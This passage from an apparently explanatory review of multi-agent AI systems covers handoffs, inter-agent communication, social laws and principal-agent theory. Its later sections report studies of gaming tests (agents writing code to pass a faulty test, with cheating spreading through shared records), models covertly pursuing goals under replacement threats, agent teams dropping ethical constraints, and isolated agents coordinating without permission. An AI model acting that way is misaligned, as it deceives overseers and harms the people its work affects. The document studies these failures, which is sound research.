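The single agent's total loss grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the team's grows in proportion to it, so the team loses less on a long enough ledger. With one-step agents, this happens at 22 transactions. Handing off after every transaction is more often than necessary, since Anchan and Sen's formula for the best number of steps per agent on a long task gives about 4.5 here. If context length did not affect accuracy, handoffs would only add loss and a single agent would always do at least as well, as Tran and Kiela argue.

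A single agent could get the same benefit as the team by stopping every few steps, writing itself a summary and clearing its context, though it would lose as much information at each handoff. Some handoffs can avoid this loss. Anchan and Sen cite a system that solved a million-step puzzle by passing on the complete position of the pieces at each step instead of a summary. Few tasks have a state that can be recorded so completely, and a summary can omit a principal's constraint as easily as a number.

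Anchan and Sen then tested the model on computer-generated ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Some transactions released or reversed an earlier one and gave only its identification number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. They first measured how often single agents failed at different context lengths and how much accuracy a handoff cost. From these measurements they predicted that a team handing off every five transactions would start to win at about 10 transactions. They then compared the two on 100 ledgers of each length:

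| Transactions | One agent had the correct final balance | Team had the correct final balance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The team won at every ledger length, as predicted. On a related measure, which ignored percentage fees because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong, the predicted success rates were within 9 percentage points of the actual ones. But the experiment used only one model on one task, and every ledger was longer than the predicted crossover, so it did not test whether a single agent wins on short ones. The estimate of the handoff loss was also too uncertain to rule out zero loss. Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis only after all the runs were complete.

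Their pilot experiment suggests that length alone may not be what makes a model fail. They gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It got the arithmetic wrong about 6% of the time with the most text, almost the same as with none. But it left out the required answer line in 25.5% of responses with the most text, up from 0% with none. On the ledgers, where each step depended on earlier ones, failures rose from under 3% per step with the shortest contexts to 71% with the longest.

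### What the agents tell each other

A handoff loss is a single number, and it doesn't identify what information was lost. Chu and Shen (2026) show in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* that accurate messages can be useless. Suppose one agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each reports its probability that the two match, both correctly report 50%, whatever they have seen, and the team learns nothing. If they report the connector types instead, the team knows whether the two match.

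Chu and Shen tested three small open models on a version in which agents also had to check properties such as capacity and temperature. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, compared with 60 of 60 when a model received the underlying facts.

Asking before answering can also help. When one agent held a table and only the other could identify the entry that mattered, asking first gave two of the models the right answer in all 100 cases. Sending as much of the table as the message limit allowed gave the right answer in 74. The third model often left out the question, so asking first didn't help it. With a compact code, the sender could fit a table of up to 64 entries into one message, and asking first no longer had an advantage.

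These tasks are artificial, but Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built those in *TeamGym* from 12 collections of real material, including contracts, tax problems, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, they looked for a set of facts that together supported the correct decision but no longer did if any one was removed. They started from the known answer and its reasoning, picked out candidate sentences, paragraphs, tables or blocks of code, and used a model to check them. They also checked that no team member could reach the decision from its own starting information.

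Park and colleagues then gave the same problems to eight language models under three conditions. In the first, a single model received all the necessary facts. In the second, each member of a team received one fact, and a coordinator chose whom to question and made the decision. In the third, the team members had to find their facts in documents they were given. Dividing the facts among a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average. Making the members find their facts lowered it by another 19.9 points.

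The 22.9 points better measure what communication failed to restore, because the team had all the information it needed and only had to share it. The comparison probably favors the single model somewhat, since Park and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once when given all the facts. Teamwork does not account for all of the further 19.9 points, because a single model given only the documents would also have to find the facts. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemma 3, are no longer the strongest available, so the gaps may be smaller today.

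Coordinators often asked for too little. In the financial problems, teams did better when members took turns contributing whatever they thought relevant than when a coordinator questioned them. The gap was 18 points when each member held one fact and 31 points when the facts were more concentrated. In the concentrated case, almost every member with a necessary fact spoke, but a coordinator that does not know what a member has may ask about only part of it. Asking first succeeded in Chu and Shen's work because the agent asking knew exactly which entry it needed.

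Other teams did worse because their members heard too much. Park and colleagues took 44 tax problems and distributed the facts so that some members had none of the necessary ones. All the members sent their messages at once. The team succeeded about 70% of the time when the members without necessary facts had no documents, but only 22.5% of the time when those members had documents to read. The members who held the necessary facts had the same information in both cases.

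To test whether the extra messages caused the failures, Park and colleagues kept all the messages fixed and had the model redo only the final decision. It succeeded 21.2% of the time with every message included, and 68.9% of the time without the messages from members who held no necessary fact. All the necessary messages were there in both cases, so the extra ones must have lowered the success rate, either by misleading the model or by giving it too much to read. A perfect reasoner would have ignored them, and the theorem that free communication never hurts depends on this ability.

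Training can improve how a team communicates. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model, with a reward based only on the quality of the team's final decision. In one experiment, the coordinator learned to ask short questions and to question every member, which it had done in 81% of problems before training. The team's average score on contract problems rose from 12% to 22%. The coordinator also questioned everyone on merger agreements, which were not part of its training, but the score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

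In another experiment without a coordinator, each speaker chose who would speak next. After training on financial problems with teams of various sizes, teams of four raised their score on new problems from 33.5% to 41.1%. The share of these problems in which every member spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%, but Park and colleagues detected no increase in the share of necessary facts members mentioned. Part of the gain in score came from teams reaching a final decision more often. Each experiment was a single training run, so another run might turn out differently.

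## Norms, and why well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group

Agents that cannot tell one another everything can still follow norms, which are rules about what not to do. Critch and Krueger put norms last among the ingredients they asked for, and illustrate the idea with the adage "The ends do not justify the means". Norms can help even when an agent's ends are exactly the principal's, because an agent that sees only part of a situation can misjudge which means will serve those ends. In Dec-Tiger, both agents want the treasure, yet they do better under a rule against opening doors than if each acts on the growl it hears.

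### Rules made in advance

The classic formal account of such rules comes from robotics. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, had in mind a university building where different people would program about 100 mobile robots. A single programmer could plan every robot's movements, but would have to start again whenever someone added a robot. The robots could instead negotiate whenever two were about to collide, but they might then be negotiating at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a middle course, a "social law" such as "keep to the right", which all the robots obey and all the programmers can rely on.

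In their model, a constraint forbids an action whenever a given condition holds. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. The designer also chooses some "focal" states, which an agent may have to move between. Under a useful law, an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is certain to take it to any other focal state, whatever the other agents lawfully do. The law must therefore forbid enough to stop agents from blocking one another, while still allowing the actions they need to move between focal states.

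If the robots move around a square grid and cannot sense one another, a law can require them all to keep moving in the same direction around a single loop that passes through every square. They never collide and always arrive, but on a 10-by-10 grid a robot needs 99 moves to reach the square directly behind it. If the robots can sense their immediate neighbors, a more complicated law with one-way lanes and priority rules makes trips much shorter. On a large grid with relatively few robots, a trip that would take *t* moves on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n* moves, where *n* is the length of the grid's side. Each robot can still choose where to go and in what order.

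Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, though Shoham and Tennenholtz identify conditions under which it takes only polynomial time. The designer has to find the law only once unless the system changes. Solving a Dec-POMDP is harder still, but the solution must achieve the highest possible reward, whereas a useful law only has to keep every goal within reach. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) shows that finding a smallest law that prevents a bad outcome is NP-hard even when the agents act only once.

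*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) adds chance and rewards to the theory. In its smallest example, two agents stand in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid. Each earns 1 for reaching the other's corner, and both get nothing if they collide. Without a law, neither can guarantee more than 0, because the other might move into its path. If a law allows only clockwise moves, each is certain to get 1. A counterclockwise law would work equally well, so the choice between the two is a convention, and someone has to make it for both agents.

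To compare laws, Fernandez and colleagues have each agent plan as if the others did nothing. They then calculate the fraction of its expected reward that each agent is guaranteed to keep when every agent follows its plan. A strict law can raise this fraction and still leave the agents worse off. For example, a speed limit of 10 miles per hour would prevent many collisions but make everyone late. In one of their simulations, where fast moves sometimes went off course, banning fast moves helped on small grids but not on larger ones.

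The door-number instruction for the two identical taxis is also a law of this kind. It forbids taxi number one from going to work and taxi number two from going home, which raises their expected payoff from 1.5 to 2.

All these results assume that the agents obey the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) explains that the theory was meant for systems with one designer, and that some laws might be irrational for agents from different designers to follow. According to *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026), relaxing the assumption of obedience has been an urgent problem for the field.

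If agents share a goal and a law prescribes the best joint policy, no agent can improve the result by breaking the law alone. But most practical laws are only good enough, so a robot that has to take the long way around an apparently empty grid may decide that a shortcut would serve the principal better. It may be right, or it may hit another robot whose programmer relied on the law. That risk is a reason for agents to follow norms even when their goals are exactly right.

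### When the agents have other goals

The models so far assume that every agent has the principal's goal. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that designers should not count on this. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone delegates work to an agent with different interests and private information. The agent can conceal what it knows or what kind of agent it is (adverse selection), or what it does after taking the job (moral hazard). Agency loss is the gap between what the principal wanted and what the principal gets. Rauba and colleagues apply these ideas to AI supervisors that hand out subtasks as well as to people.

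One example of moral hazard is a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard a miner works, only whether the miner finds $2,000 or $500 worth of gold. The chance of the larger find is two thirds with hard work and one third without. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

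AI teams have hidden information. A supervisor doesn't automatically see everything its subagents have read, often doesn't see their reasoning, and can't easily predict their behavior from their weights. Reading their logs would help, but Rauba and colleagues argue that checking takes substantial resources and that an agent with different aims may distort what it reveals. As evidence that aims can diverge, they cite experiments in which models covertly pursued goals of their own.

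Some of these experiments staged a conflict, for example by threatening a model with replacement, so they show that aims can diverge but not how often they do in ordinary teams. The economic remedy would also need adapting. A bonus works on the miner because the owner knows that the miner wants money, but nobody can be as sure of a language model's aims.

A group can also fail without any agent having the wrong goal. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate the possible causes in a model where several people each delegate to their own AI agent. They define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

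| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | How close an agent comes to its best response to what the others do |
| Collective | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another | How much of the available gain from cooperation the agents achieve |

In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars can each take the autobahn or a beach road. A car on the autobahn gets 6 if it is alone and 3 if both cars take it, while a car on the beach road gets 2 if it is alone and 0 if both take it. The autobahn is better whatever the other car does, so two individually capable cars both take it and get 3 each. If they split up, they would average 4. This loss would occur even if each car's goals exactly matched its passenger's. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games such a loss comes arbitrarily close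 to the largest possible one, even though every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and makes no mistakes.

They also prove an upper limit on how far the principals' average welfare can fall below the best achievable. Apart from scaling factors, the limit has four parts. The first grows with the agents' misalignment with their principals. The second is the loss that the agents' individual mistakes can cause. The third is (1 − *C*) times the gap between the best outcome and the worst Nash equilibrium, where *C* is the agents' collective capability. The fourth is zero if all the agents have the same preferences.

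One can apply Sourbut and colleagues' model to a fleet that serves one person, a case they do not analyze, by giving all the principals and agents the same utility function. The misalignment part and the remainder are then zero, which leaves the loss from individual mistakes and the loss from settling on a worse equilibrium than necessary. In the taxi game, the best outcome is worth 2, and the worst Nash equilibrium, in which both taxis toss coins, is worth 1.5. Coin-tossing taxis therefore lose 0.5 and have a collective capability of 0. The law about door numbers raises their collective capability to 1 and removes the loss.

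On this reading, norms are useful even with perfect alignment because they can raise collective capability. Sourbut and colleagues do not make this claim. The measure can show how much a norm helps but not which norm to choose, since it does not account for how the agents manage to cooperate.

### Teams that drop a constraint

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, a study led by Anthropic researchers. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running the same model, and repeated the comparison with five models. In ten of the tasks, which were based on conduct that had led to enforcement actions by US federal agencies, the agents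 acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal. In the other two, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles and to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

One client was a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. Its most profitable customers were often poor. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target them and proposed helping customers with their finances instead. A team of copies proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes, offering them automatic refinancing, and preparing paperwork to defend the practice to regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

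A panel of AI models scored each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7, based on how well it followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Across the ten consultancy tasks, single Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents refused more often, and refusals usually scored very high, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, single agents averaged 0.72 and teams 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, so these ratings are better evidence that the gap exists than of its exact size.

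Shen and colleagues identify two likely causes from the transcripts. Managers divided the work into narrow subtasks, and agents assigned to financial projections or web searches did not consider whether the whole plan was acceptable. Some agents objected, but their coworkers ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

The news task shows that when agents divide up the work, the result can contradict the team's own rules. In one run, one agent wrote documentation that included the goal of limiting misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be misinformation. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% of a single agent's.

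Reviewers were little help. They tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. In another run of the news task, an agent that had written a more balanced algorithm approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation. Shen and colleagues write that simple review-based remedies did not close the gap, but they give no figures. Changing the size of the consultancy or who could email whom also made little difference.

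A newer model helped more, but not on every task. The table gives the average ethics gap between single agents and teams, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, single agents and teams improved equally with Opus 4.5, so the gap between them stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 had a large gap, as Opus 4.1 did. The two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. All five models are now at least a year old, so the results do not show how large the gap is in teams of current models.

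The study tested the same model alone and in teams, so it shows that a norm instilled by training can hold in one arrangement and fail in another. It does not establish why, because the teams differed from the single agents in several ways at once, and the proposed causes come from reading transcripts rather than from changing one factor at a time.

### When breaking a rule is contagious

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that changed one thing at a time, using six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by, for example, making its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

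When copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put copies in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions. An automatic check marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling agents how acceptance worked. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read this sentence, while team members with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

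Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, Vaid planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the record and measured how many agents cheated:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
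| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

All these agents had the same written rule, so the record must have changed how much weight they gave it. One explanation is that agents took acceptance as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the same code appeared with an added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that honest code always failed, which may be why many copied cheats even without approval. An AI reviewer marked 172 cheats and rejected all but one, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.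 Catching a violation therefore solves only part of the principal's problem if other agents can still see it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent always cheated, and nothing was marked as accepted. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence of contagion than the experiments with planted records because, apart from the planted cheater, the agents' own behavior determined who had a cheating neighbor. Some agents may have cheated because they faced the same tempting problem as their neighbors. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

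These results are a problem for a theory that assumes agents obey norms. Fernandez and colleagues describe earlier work on whether a norm still achieves its purpose if a given number of agents break it. Vaid's experiments suggest that this number isn't fixed, because one visible violation can lead to many more.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After such a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the warning came later. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A principal could also stop agents from seeing one another's work, but they would lose the benefits of communication, and the separation might not hold. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated without permission, which is the kind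 of unwanted coordination that Critch and Krueger feared.
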